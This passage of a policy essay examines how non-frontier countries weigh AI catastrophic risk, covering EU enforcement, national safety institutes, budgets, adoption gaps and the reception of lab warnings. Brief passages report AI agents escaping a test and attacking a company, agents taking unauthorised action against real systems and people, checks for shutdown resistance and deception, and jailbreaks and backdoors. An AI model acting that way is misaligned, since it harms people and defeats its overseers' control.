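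The delay was part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules, so it shouldn't be read as a judgement about catastrophic risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, covering subjects including farming, chemicals and cars. The EU also delayed rules on near-term harms and kept those closest to catastrophic risk. That could reflect concern about catastrophe, but it also suits European industry, because thousands of European firms would have to comply with the high-risk rules, while the duties for the most powerful models fall largely on American companies.

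Enforcement is a better test of how seriously the EU takes those duties, and its record so far is mixed. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The same reporting found that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. This hesitation is an example of the influence explanation, even though the EU has more influence than any other trailing region.

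By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. A regulator that cannot check those declarations has much less power than the law appears to give it.

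### Safety institutes and their missing powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body with a mandate to evaluate AI: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings, while the others test, publish and advise.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference, but it tests only the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order a company to change one. Canada is expanding its own institute without adding duties for developers. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's priority was commercialisation, and that its voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers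 had not signed it.

These institutes matter for the trust explanation even without enforcement powers. In July 2026 the British institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A government that suspects American labs of exaggerating now has similar findings from a public body that sells no models. That government still has to trust the British institute, because most governments have no institute of their own to repeat the tests.

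Institutes share methods and run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Schwab and colleagues list no evaluation body in Kenya, the only African founding member. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). If so, India had still not joined, although it has an institute.

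Published figures on budgets and staff are scarce. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers but not its budget, so an institute with a dozen engineers counts the same in their data as one with two hundred.

### What "safety" means in New Delhi

India's testing focuses more on reliability in Indian conditions than on extreme risks. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in February 2026 that identifying the risks of frontier AI was not enough and that governments needed tools to measure and address them. He gave language as an example. Developers test most models mainly in English, but India has 22 official languages, so nobody knows how reliable a model's safeguards or medical advice are in many of them.

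Singh was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Five research and civil society organisations founded it, including Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, the founder and director of Digital Futures Lab, explained that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local groups can spot problems that laboratory tests miss. The network planned five projects for its first year:

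- multilingual benchmarks;
- a classification of harms related to gender;
- guidance for governments on buying AI;
- better evaluation methods, applied first to effects on jobs;
- tests of AI in health information systems.

None of these is about weapons or loss of control, but they are not trivial. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described how the local phrase for "her waters have broken" literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. An error like that can kill patients in thousands of clinics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) argues that harms in developing countries are under-documented and rarely a priority in global policy. Officials who associate "AI safety" with engineered pathogens may therefore seem more worried than officials who associate it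 with errors in maternity care, although the two groups are worried about different things.

Thigo gave a different reason for the gap. He called the network "timely but also late", because international safety discussions had excluded the Global South, and said that governance was fundamentally about power. He described "the global north of artificial intelligence" as "two countries and a few companies", which would exclude most of Europe too.

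### Little concern or little power

Weak law on frontier AI could reflect little concern about catastrophe or little power over developers abroad, and most of the legal evidence fits the second explanation. Governments put duties on ministries, banks, online platforms and their own agencies, which they already have power over. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a model can do. Almost half of the duties to assess risk fall on public authorities. The Australian state of New South Wales cannot tell OpenAI how to train a model, but it requires its own agencies to ask whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These mandatory questions suggest that the state government takes loss of control seriously. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without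 a frontier developer should concentrate on how AI is used, and most of them already do.

But a lack of influence over foreign labs cannot explain every gap. Any country can require its own hospitals and power companies to report serious AI incidents, yet ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own. Countries can also regulate developers at home, but the government of Canada, where Cohere is based, has chosen not to legally require model developers to evaluate their models. These gaps could reflect low concern, a wish to protect local industry, a shortage of officials or, sometimes, older laws that already cover the danger. Making a biological weapon, for example, is a crime in many countries with or without a chatbot's help, so the near-absence of AI-specific bans on it is weak evidence of low concern.

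The EU and South Korea also show that a jurisdiction without a frontier developer can write binding rules for foreign ones. Whether Kenya could enforce such rules is much more doubtful, because a lab would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market. Labs would lose more by leaving Japan or India, which have large economies or hundreds of millions of users, so weak law there is more of a choice.

The most useful new data would compare what each government does about the things it can control with what it does about the things it can't. A government that is worried but powerless would probably have strict rules for its own power grid, serious spending on cyber defence and disease surveillance, and no rules on training models in California. A government that isn't worried would probably be lax about both. Researchers could sort the provisions in Schwab and colleagues' study this way if they added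 budgets and the security laws it left out.

Drafting records would also help. If officials proposed a duty on frontier developers and ministers removed it, the reasons they gave in private would be more useful evidence than the finished law. Repeating the survey in 2027 could test the effect of the summer's incidents. If governments tighten domestic AI rules after 2026 without gaining new leverage over the labs, the most likely reason is that they have become more worried.

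## What governments and developers buy and build

Spending is good evidence of what governments want, because a data centre costs money from the first day, while a law costs little until someone has to enforce it. The choices of businesses and programmers show what people in trailing countries need from AI when nobody is asking them about policy. Neither the spending nor the choices are direct evidence of what anyone believes about catastrophic risk.

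### Who uses AI, and what stops the rest

In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. By the second quarter the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Microsoft figures relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the relative gap hardly changed because use grew by about 5% in both groups.

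These averages hide low adoption in the poorest countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Those figures leave out people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations was wider. The Bank also found that one in five small firms in six developing economies used AI chatbots, modestly below the American share. But it surveyed only registered firms with at least five workers, which excludes market stalls and most family farms.

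Many of the obstacles to using AI are general problems of infrastructure and education. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Firms that do not use AI mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's co-location data centre capacity (space that companies rent for their servers), according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI foundations emerging opportunities for developing countries* (2025), so their users depend on servers abroad.

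Language raises the cost further. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the African digital consultancy Qhala, estimates that training a model in African languages can cost 3 to 30 times as much as in English, because so little text exists in digital form. Her estimate appears in 华侨网's *训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. Governments cannot easily pay to close such gaps. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and that governments often do a poor job of measuring the full budget cost of AI industrial policy.

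A better model would solve few of these problems. Kapur and Rosenberg's *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a New America study based on interviews, surveys and case studies, concludes that adoption depends more on how well AI fits local systems than on benchmark scores. In one World Bank example, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. In another, a tutoring system in Ghana designed for basic phones and weak connections produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for as little as $5 per student.

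The World Bank makes the stakes argument directly. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and raise productivity in 16.2%, compared with 14.2% and 18.7% in high-income countries. (The foreword to its main report gives higher automation figures, under a tenth and over a third, but the ratio is similar.) Poorer countries would gain almost as much as rich ones and lose far less. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, concludes that they should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. His advice doesn't follow from the job figures, because a catastrophe would also harm countries with few office workers. It would follow if poorer countries could do nothing about the danger, which is the influence explanation.

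### How developers choose between American and Chinese models

Developers in Africa choose AI models based mostly on price, language and control. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google research scientist in Uganda, tested American and Chinese models before building Sunflower, which gives farmers weather reports and advice in more than 30 Ugandan languages. He chose Alibaba's Qwen because it handled those languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

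In June 2026, a million tokens (fragments of text) of output cost about $3.40 from Moonshot's Kimi, $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to figures relayed by 华侨网. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, spent about $25,000 adapting a Chinese model to a million legal files and maintaining it. He told journalists that a service like Claude would have cost more than $1 million. His figures differ by a factor of forty, compared with seven to nine for the listed prices. Some of the gap may come from running a downloaded model himself instead of paying for each use, and some from overestimating what the American service would have cost. Xinhua, which repeats his claim, is Chinese state media.

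Control also matters. Some African developers compare using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home, according to *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. A company that downloads a model can keep customer records on its own servers, and nobody else can switch the model off. The American suspension of June 2026 made the risk of being cut off easier to imagine. But the company then needs powerful chips, servers and engineers. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) observes that dependence therefore moves to the suppliers of hardware and cloud computing.

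Many buyers use both Chinese and American models. The Nigerian insurance platform Curacel runs a Chinese model for coding, sorting documents and some customer requests, and keeps Western models for more complex or sensitive work. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, has said that African countries want the strengths of both American and Chinese technology. Mwebaze used Google's open-weight Gemma for later work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, explains that Gemma's smaller versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read. She concludes that developers who choose Chinese technology do so for what it offers, not because they favor China.

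In South-east Asia the considerations are similar. Writing in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan names four problems of access:

- price, since the region may end up with cheaper, weaker models while richer customers get the best;
- political availability, since a country that is neither an adversary nor a priority market may face delays or missing features;
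- language, since a model that works well in English may fail in Khmer or Tamil;
- switching, since a public agency may find that moving to another supplier is too disruptive once a system is running.

She expects governments to hedge between suppliers, as they do in other areas of great-power rivalry.

Market share is hard to measure. Chinese open models account for about half of the use on OpenRouter, a marketplace with more than 400 models, up from under a quarter a year earlier, according to 张. But in the spring one Chinese company, Xiaomi, had three times OpenAI's share there, according to ORF Middle East, an affiliate of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation. OpenAI plainly has far more customers than that implies, and most of them buy from it directly. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures reflect their preferences rather than the whole market.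 Munga counts more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen and 83,000 of Google's models, but nobody knows how many are in daily use.

### Whether buyers care about safety testing

None of the developers in the accounts by 张 and allAfrica gives safety testing as a reason for choosing a model, though the journalists may not have asked about it. The closest they come to a safety concern is a political one. allAfrica reports that Sunflower gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, which led its makers to turn to Google for another project. Munga attributes the switch to Gemma's technical advantages. Both reasons may have played a part, but neither concerns weapons or loss of control.

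Buyers also have little reason to ask about catastrophic risk. A company that digitises court records will test whether a model invents rulings, because those errors would harm the company. But when a model refuses to help someone design a pathogen, the benefit goes mostly to strangers abroad.

The safeguards of open and closed models differ mainly in who controls them. Developers of both kinds can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model can also monitor use, block accounts, check who its customers are and correct weaknesses after release. OpenAI, for example, put stricter automated safeguards on GPT-5.5 and gave vetted security specialists wider access, according to ORF Middle East. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer loses these controls over that copy. The user can then retrain it to weaken its refusals or add stricter filters,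 so the same model may be safe in one office and dangerous elsewhere.

Closed models are not secure against determined attackers. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects hostile states and criminals to get near-leading capabilities from stolen or "jailbroken" models (those tricked into ignoring their safeguards) as well as from open ones. ORF Middle East notes that an open licence does not rule out a deliberate backdoor, because developers of open models usually keep their training data and methods private.

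Governments could change what AI suppliers test for by requiring specific tests as a condition of sale. Low- and middle-income countries spend roughly $5.4 trillion a year on public procurement (Ohlenburg and Chia, 2026, *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*), although AI is a small share so far. Few governments are ready to set such requirements. More than half of the government agencies that the World Bank surveyed have no system for evaluating how well their AI performs, let alone whether it could help someone make a weapon.

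### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states have made the largest purchases relative to their populations, and accepted conditions in return. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to stop American technology from being diverted, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

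These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips away from China and bring money to the United States. They do not require either buyer to test models for dangerous capabilities, but the deals show that a rich country will accept intrusive terms in exchange for computing power. An exporter that wanted safety conditions could probably get some, at least from buyers with no comparable alternative. The Gulf's eagerness also doesn't fit the simple form of the stakes explanation well, because these states are wealthy and do not urgently need a first diagnostic tool. They may see AI as a replacement for oil revenue, which would give them a great deal to lose by waiting.

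### Sovereign AI budgets in India and Europe

India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, which is the $1.25 billion that Chatham House cites. The official breakdown gives a rare chance to compare spending on access and safety:

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971 | 19% |
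| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Data sets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

Administration takes up the remaining 1%. The safety budget is about $2.5 million, much of it for work on bias, privacy and similar near-term harms.

The EU's sums are larger, and its safety spending is harder to isolate. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The initial plan set aside €20 billion of this for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. If each of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit cost €200,000 a year, a generous estimate, they would cost €40 million over five years, equal to 0.2% of the gigafactory fund.

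Chips cost much more than test engineers, so a government could take catastrophe very seriously and still spend most of its money on computing. The five-hundredfold difference between these shares therefore doesn't measure how much more India and the EU care about access than about safety. The EU also makes developers pay for much of the testing it requires. The absolute amounts are more informative. With $2.5 million over five years, India could hire a small team to work on near-term harms, but it could not also regularly test whether frontier models can help with weapons. That budget could mean that India doubts the danger or that it expects American and British institutes to do the work.

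### Does a good-enough model suffice?

Both programmes raise the question of how good a country's AI needs to be. Siddharth Yadav argues in ORF Middle East's analysis that Chinese open models are already adequate for most business work. DeepSeek's V4 costs about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and once a model is adequate, price is the main factor in the decision. Chan similarly thinks that for many public agencies and small firms in South-east Asia, price differences matter more than small differences in benchmark scores.

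Leicht disagrees, and his main argument is about competition. A firm with a slightly worse model may lose its customers to one with a better model, much as a high-frequency trader loses by microseconds. A government with weaker AI could find itself swamped by machine-written legal challenges and regulatory filings. A country with weaker AI than its attackers has a security deficit. He therefore wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with leading developers, because ordinary subscriptions give little protection against three dangers:

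1. A supplier raises its prices. The remedy is to make models easy to swap.
2. A supplier runs short of computing power and serves others first. The remedy is to buy from data centres in several places.
3. A supplier's government cuts the country off. No remedy is complete, but a country can keep secure computers for military and intelligence work and a weaker model from a trusted ally in reserve.

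Leicht also helped write a proposal for exporting American AI to allies, and his advice suits American sellers. His practical recommendations are closer to his opponents' than the dispute suggests, since Yadav and the World Bank also want buyers to be able to change suppliers. They mainly disagree about how much to pay for AI that is a few months more advanced, and about national models. Leicht thinks any attempt to reach the frontier alone wastes money, and warns that governments protect their national champions by forcing inferior products on everyone else.

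The good-enough side has the better case on growth in poorer countries. Leicht's examples come from high-frequency trading and AI development, where tiny advantages are unusually valuable. In most of the economy, the number of people using AI probably matters more than a tiny advantage. If every user gains equally, raising use in the Global South to the North's level would bring as much benefit as making AI 78% more valuable to each existing user. But the evidence for the benefits of cheap AI is also thin. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Leicht's argument is stronger for Singapore or Germany, where most firms already have electricity, skilled staff and foreign rivals.

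### A bank's software as a test case

The good-enough view is hardest to defend in security. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Officials in several countries reacted quickly, according to ORF Middle East. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments corporation and called the threat "unprecedented". Singapore's financial regulator summoned the heads of major banks. Germany's central bank called for European access to the model, while the Swiss financial regulator FINMA warned that uncontrolled, broad availability would itself be a systemic risk.

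Suppose a national bank runs its payments on common software and code written by its contractors. Most of its defensive work is routine, such as sorting alerts and reviewing small changes. A cheap open model can do this on the bank's own servers, so no source code leaves the bank. If criminals attack with downloadable models, the bank can use the same models to look for flaws in its code before they do.

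An attacker with a newer model could easily find flaws that the bank's older model missed. Mythos found flaws in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of expert testing. If a flaw is in common software, the bank can benefit from other people's access to better models, because the software's makers can fix it for everyone. But nobody outside will examine the contractors' code. Open models trail frontier models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, and during that time the bank is exposed to anyone who has obtained frontier capabilities by other means.

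Leicht is therefore right about part of the bank's work. But the bank may not need the best model every day. A vetted company with frontier access could examine the bank's code each time a much stronger model appears. This would be cheaper than a national supply agreement and would spread dangerous capabilities less widely. The bank would still have to fix the flaws the company finds. Open models can already turn security fixes into attacks, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, so a bank that takes months to install updates could be breached by an attacker with a mediocre model.

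How much trailing countries would lose from a slowdown of frontier AI depends partly on whether existing models are good enough for them. If those models meet most of their needs, these countries would give up little in the short run, and the stakes explanation gives them only a weak reason to oppose a slowdown. Cheap models would eventually stop improving too, since their makers learn from the frontier, but developers could still spend years adapting current ones to languages such as Luganda or Khmer. If Leicht is right, falling behind harms a country, but his main argument is about relative position, which would not change if a slowdown bound every developer. An importer would lose more from a slowdown that only some developers obeyed, because its banks would then face attackers whose models kept improving.

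## How warnings from the leading labs are received abroad

Many of the warnings that might persuade a government to back a slowdown come from the companies that sell frontier models. Officials in trailing countries therefore have to assess the companies' motives as well as the danger, and much of the argument abroad is about how far those motives should count against the warnings.

### What the heads of the labs have said

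Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned publicly that AI poses grave dangers. In February 2025 Hassabis said that cooperation on AI "has to be international", because nations would otherwise compete (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). All three attended the New Delhi summit a year later. Hassabis told the BBC there that research into AI's threats was urgent, and named misuse by malicious people and loss of human control as the main threats (Malay Mail, 2026). Altman forecast superintelligence in his speech (Digital Watch, transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026).

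Amodei later published detailed proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Hassabis did so in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The table draws on these essays and on Altman's speech.

| | How soon | Dangers | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" in a year or two, if present trends continue | Cyberattacks now, biological weapons perhaps soon, loss of control perhaps not long after | Compulsory outside testing, and a government power to block or reverse a release |
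| Altman | Early superintelligence perhaps within a couple of years | Engineered pathogens; power concentrated in one company or country | Wide access to AI, and perhaps an international body like the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA |
| Hassabis | AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities in "a few short years" | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control over self-improving systems | An American testing body, voluntary at first, that could coordinate a slowdown |

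All three hedge. Altman called his own forecast extraordinary and said that OpenAI could be wrong.

The warnings also came with business announcements and optimism about AI's benefits. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) records a speech of about five minutes in New Delhi in which Amodei warned of misuse, job losses and models acting on their own, and announced an office in Bengaluru and a partnership with the Indian company Infosys. At the same summit he said that AI's benefits were more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026). That is close to the stakes explanation, and a minister could accept everything Amodei said and still decide to buy as much AI as possible.

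When the BBC asked Hassabis whether he could slow AI down to give experts more time, he said his company was "only one player in the ecosystem", according to Ittefaq (2026). His answer is close to the influence explanation, and it would be far more justified coming from a country with no frontier lab.

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes executives in New Delhi talking about short timelines while their companies made voluntary commitments that focused much less on severe risks than the ones they had made in Seoul.

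### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

A common complaint is that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from disinformation, biased systems and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan come close to it when they argue that the most important AI risks for African countries are already present. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said that identifying frontier risks was not enough. In remarks that appear in PMIndia's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for watermarks on AI content and more vigilance about child safety. None of these people said the warnings were false. The complaint is about priorities, and it holds only if attention is scarce and warnings of catastrophe use it up.

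Attention is scarce in a ministry with a handful of AI specialists. The other premise, that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from near-term harms, is weaker, and the New Delhi summit offers a rough test of it. Governments left catastrophe out of the declaration, so near-term harms should have received more attention if the premise were right. Sangeeta Mahapatra, a researcher at a German institute, saw little sign of this. In GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), she describes officials and technology leaders debating access to key models while rising electricity demand and potential job losses went unaddressed.

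The declaration had a section on energy efficiency, and both Amodei and Altman talked about job losses on stage, so "unaddressed" is too strong. But if Mahapatra is broadly right, discussion of access took up the time. Commercial influence is another possible reason these issues got less attention. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credit India with a less Western-centric agenda but describe criticism of "corporate capture" and of the physical exclusion of civil society groups. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* makes a similar point about Paris, where public-interest AI was formally on the agenda but the news was mostly about President Macron promoting French companies.

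The complaint is stronger when it concerns budgets. The small team that India's safety budget could pay for might reasonably check a model's medical advice in Marathi before checking whether it can help design a pathogen. Larger institutions face this choice less often, because a duty to report serious incidents or a large staff of competent testers helps against both kinds of harm.

### Who gains when a lab warns

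American official Michael Kratsios gave the bluntest version of the charge that warnings protect incumbents when he told the New Delhi summit that a focus on "speculative risks" does so. People in trailing countries have made related complaints about power. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that AI governance was fundamentally about it. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, argued at Davos in 2025 for a decentralised approach that gives many actors access to AI, according to a summary by Digital Watch. The suspicion has a precedent in India's description of the nuclear treaties as "nuclear apartheid". As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

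1. Strict rules cost a newcomer more, relative to its size, than they cost an established lab.
2. The established labs are asking for strict rules.
3. So the labs warn of catastrophe to hold newcomers back, and other countries should ignore them.

The first premise is right about any fixed cost, such as a testing department. The second is much truer than it was. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) notes that Altman told the New Delhi summit that the world urgently needed to regulate AI, though a year earlier he had warned that too tight an approach could hold the United States back.

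Hassabis's plan shows how hard it is to tell a safety rule from a barrier to entry. Models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Mistral would therefore face no burden until it became a serious competitor, which is when an incumbent would most like it to face one. It would then have to pass an American test to sell in the United States. Industry would pay most of the testing body's costs, and the leading labs would be consulted on the early tests. However, a majority of the board would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and the body would eventually write tests that the labs had not seen. The plan would also govern only the American market, so a Kenyan company could still download an untested Chinese model.

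The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a warning can serve its author's interests and still be correct. The labs also warn about their own products. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, which suits a company whose best models are closed. But he stressed that the major labs' future models would be dangerous too. Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's releases. These admissions are risky for the labs, since a worried government may act on them. They also advertise the labs' products, because a model that could help an expert attacker sounds worth paying for.

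A warning from a self-interested lab should still raise an official's estimate of the danger, but by less than a warning from a disinterested source. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A source with nothing to sell would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate to 50%. A lab that profits from sounding powerful might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 14%. These numbers are invented, but a lab's warning should never make the official less worried as long as the lab is at least somewhat more likely to warn of real dangers than of imaginary ones.

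Leicht reports in *The Awareness Gap* that visits by the heads of AI labs made many European policymakers more wary of grand claims about AI progress, because they suspected a business motive. The policymakers may have been reasoning well. If they had treated earlier claims as disinterested, then learned from the visits how much the labs wanted to sell them something, they should have lowered the estimate from 50% back towards 14%. Evidence from people who don't sell models, such as the British institute's record of agents taking unauthorised action during its tests, would address this wariness better than more visits.

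Altman says that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin" and that people need power over AI as well as tools, which sounds like the opposite of protecting incumbents. But OpenAI mostly offers other countries the use of its models. More than 100 million people in India use ChatGPT every week, but widespread use of a model gives people very little say over how the next one is built, so a critic like Mensch would have no reason to be satisfied with it.

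### The link with export controls

China suspects that talk of danger gives Washington a respectable reason to withhold chips. But when its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked American investment restrictions in 2024, he also warned of AI's dangers, so he objected to the restrictions rather than to the idea that AI is risky.

Critics who make the stronger charge, that the warnings exist to justify the controls, can cite Amodei's essay. He lists chip export controls, along with transparency laws, among the measures that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have pursued. He credits the controls with a major part of America's lead and wants them expanded. He also argues that democracies should form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to others. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second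 World War.

At least one leading lab, Anthropic, links safety with restrictions on China. But most of Amodei's case for the restrictions concerns military power and the use of AI for repression, and it would stand even if no AI system could escape human control. A Chinese official has good reason to see Anthropic as an opponent, but much less reason to think it made up the danger of losing control. China's own standards committee also lists that danger. Not all the labs' proposals single out China. Hassabis doesn't call for chip controls in his essay, and the tests he proposes would apply to both American and Chinese models.

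A reasonable safety argument for controls is that a leader with a wide margin has room to be careful. The race models support this when the laggard is far behind. But the leader must also use its lead for caution, and Hassabis gives reason to doubt that this is happening. He writes that mitigating the risks takes time and space, that the field is allowing itself neither, and that progress at the frontier is outpacing the understanding of it. If he is right, the controls have so far improved safety less than their supporters might have hoped.

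Other trailing countries have a different problem with Amodei's coalition. In one passage he would deny supplies to "adversaries", and in another to everyone outside the coalition. The difference would matter greatly to Indonesia or Kenya, which might want to buy from both American and Chinese companies. Amodei says members should help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, the coalition should welcome states that meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. He also wants staying outside to become steadily less attractive. A government that values its freedom to choose suppliers may hear warnings attached to that offer as pressure to take sides.

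### Whether progress is slower than the labs say

Many governments may ignore the warnings simply because they do not expect AI to become so powerful. Leicht, in *The Delhi Gap*, describes attending two summits at once. One was a trade fair where almost everyone thought of AI as a product like any other. The other was a small group, mainly the three leading labs and some of the American delegation, who expected AI to transform the world within years. He says most of the first group believed that:

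- capabilities at the frontier had levelled off or soon would;
- most of the economic value would go to whoever spread existing AI through the economy;
- a good-enough domestic model would beat a leading foreign one for almost every purpose.

The first of these beliefs now looks wrong. Within two months of the summit, Anthropic restricted the release of a model because it was so good at finding software flaws. The other two beliefs could still hold, since a government that misjudges the frontier can still be right to spend its next dollar on electricity, training and language data.

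The labs have also given officials some reasons for doubt. Digital Watch has reported that Altman "again adjusted" his timeline for artificial general intelligence. Amodei concedes that a few years ago AI looked to most people like a consumer app or cryptocurrency. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that detailed rules might miss the most important risks, so it mainly asked for transparency. Amodei now thinks it is time for binding regulation. A government that passed no binding law in 2024 was therefore doing roughly what Anthropic thought sensible then, though its reasons may have been worse.

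Leicht's main evidence that governments underrate AI is their response to the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced American chips. India was in the second tier, and the EU's members were split between tiers, which threatened joint projects. Leicht expected outrage and hard bargaining, but says there was no meaningful public reaction. That overstates the silence, since the European Commission publicly expressed concern about limits on exports to some member states. His exception was the UAE, which knew it had money and energy to offer. The Trump administration scrapped the framework partly to make a deal with the UAE possible.

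This is decent evidence that few governments treated chips as a matter of national survival, but weaker evidence about their forecasts. Some governments may have had no leverage, negotiated quietly, or guessed correctly that the next administration would change the rule.

Greater awareness would not necessarily make governments more cautious. Leicht criticises inferior national models and lone attempts at the frontier, and he also warns that countries which underrate AI may sell companies that control part of the supply chain too cheaply and fail to prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue. These are reasons to secure access sooner or to prepare for AI's economic effects, rather than reasons to prevent a catastrophe. People who expect fast progress are not necessarily concerned about safety either. Leicht counts some of the American delegation among them, yet Kratsios, who led it, dismissed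 a focus on safety. Awareness could still lead to restraint, since Leicht says a country that realised it had been left behind might try to slow AI down, for instance by withholding the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. It would do so to protect its position, whatever it thought about catastrophe.

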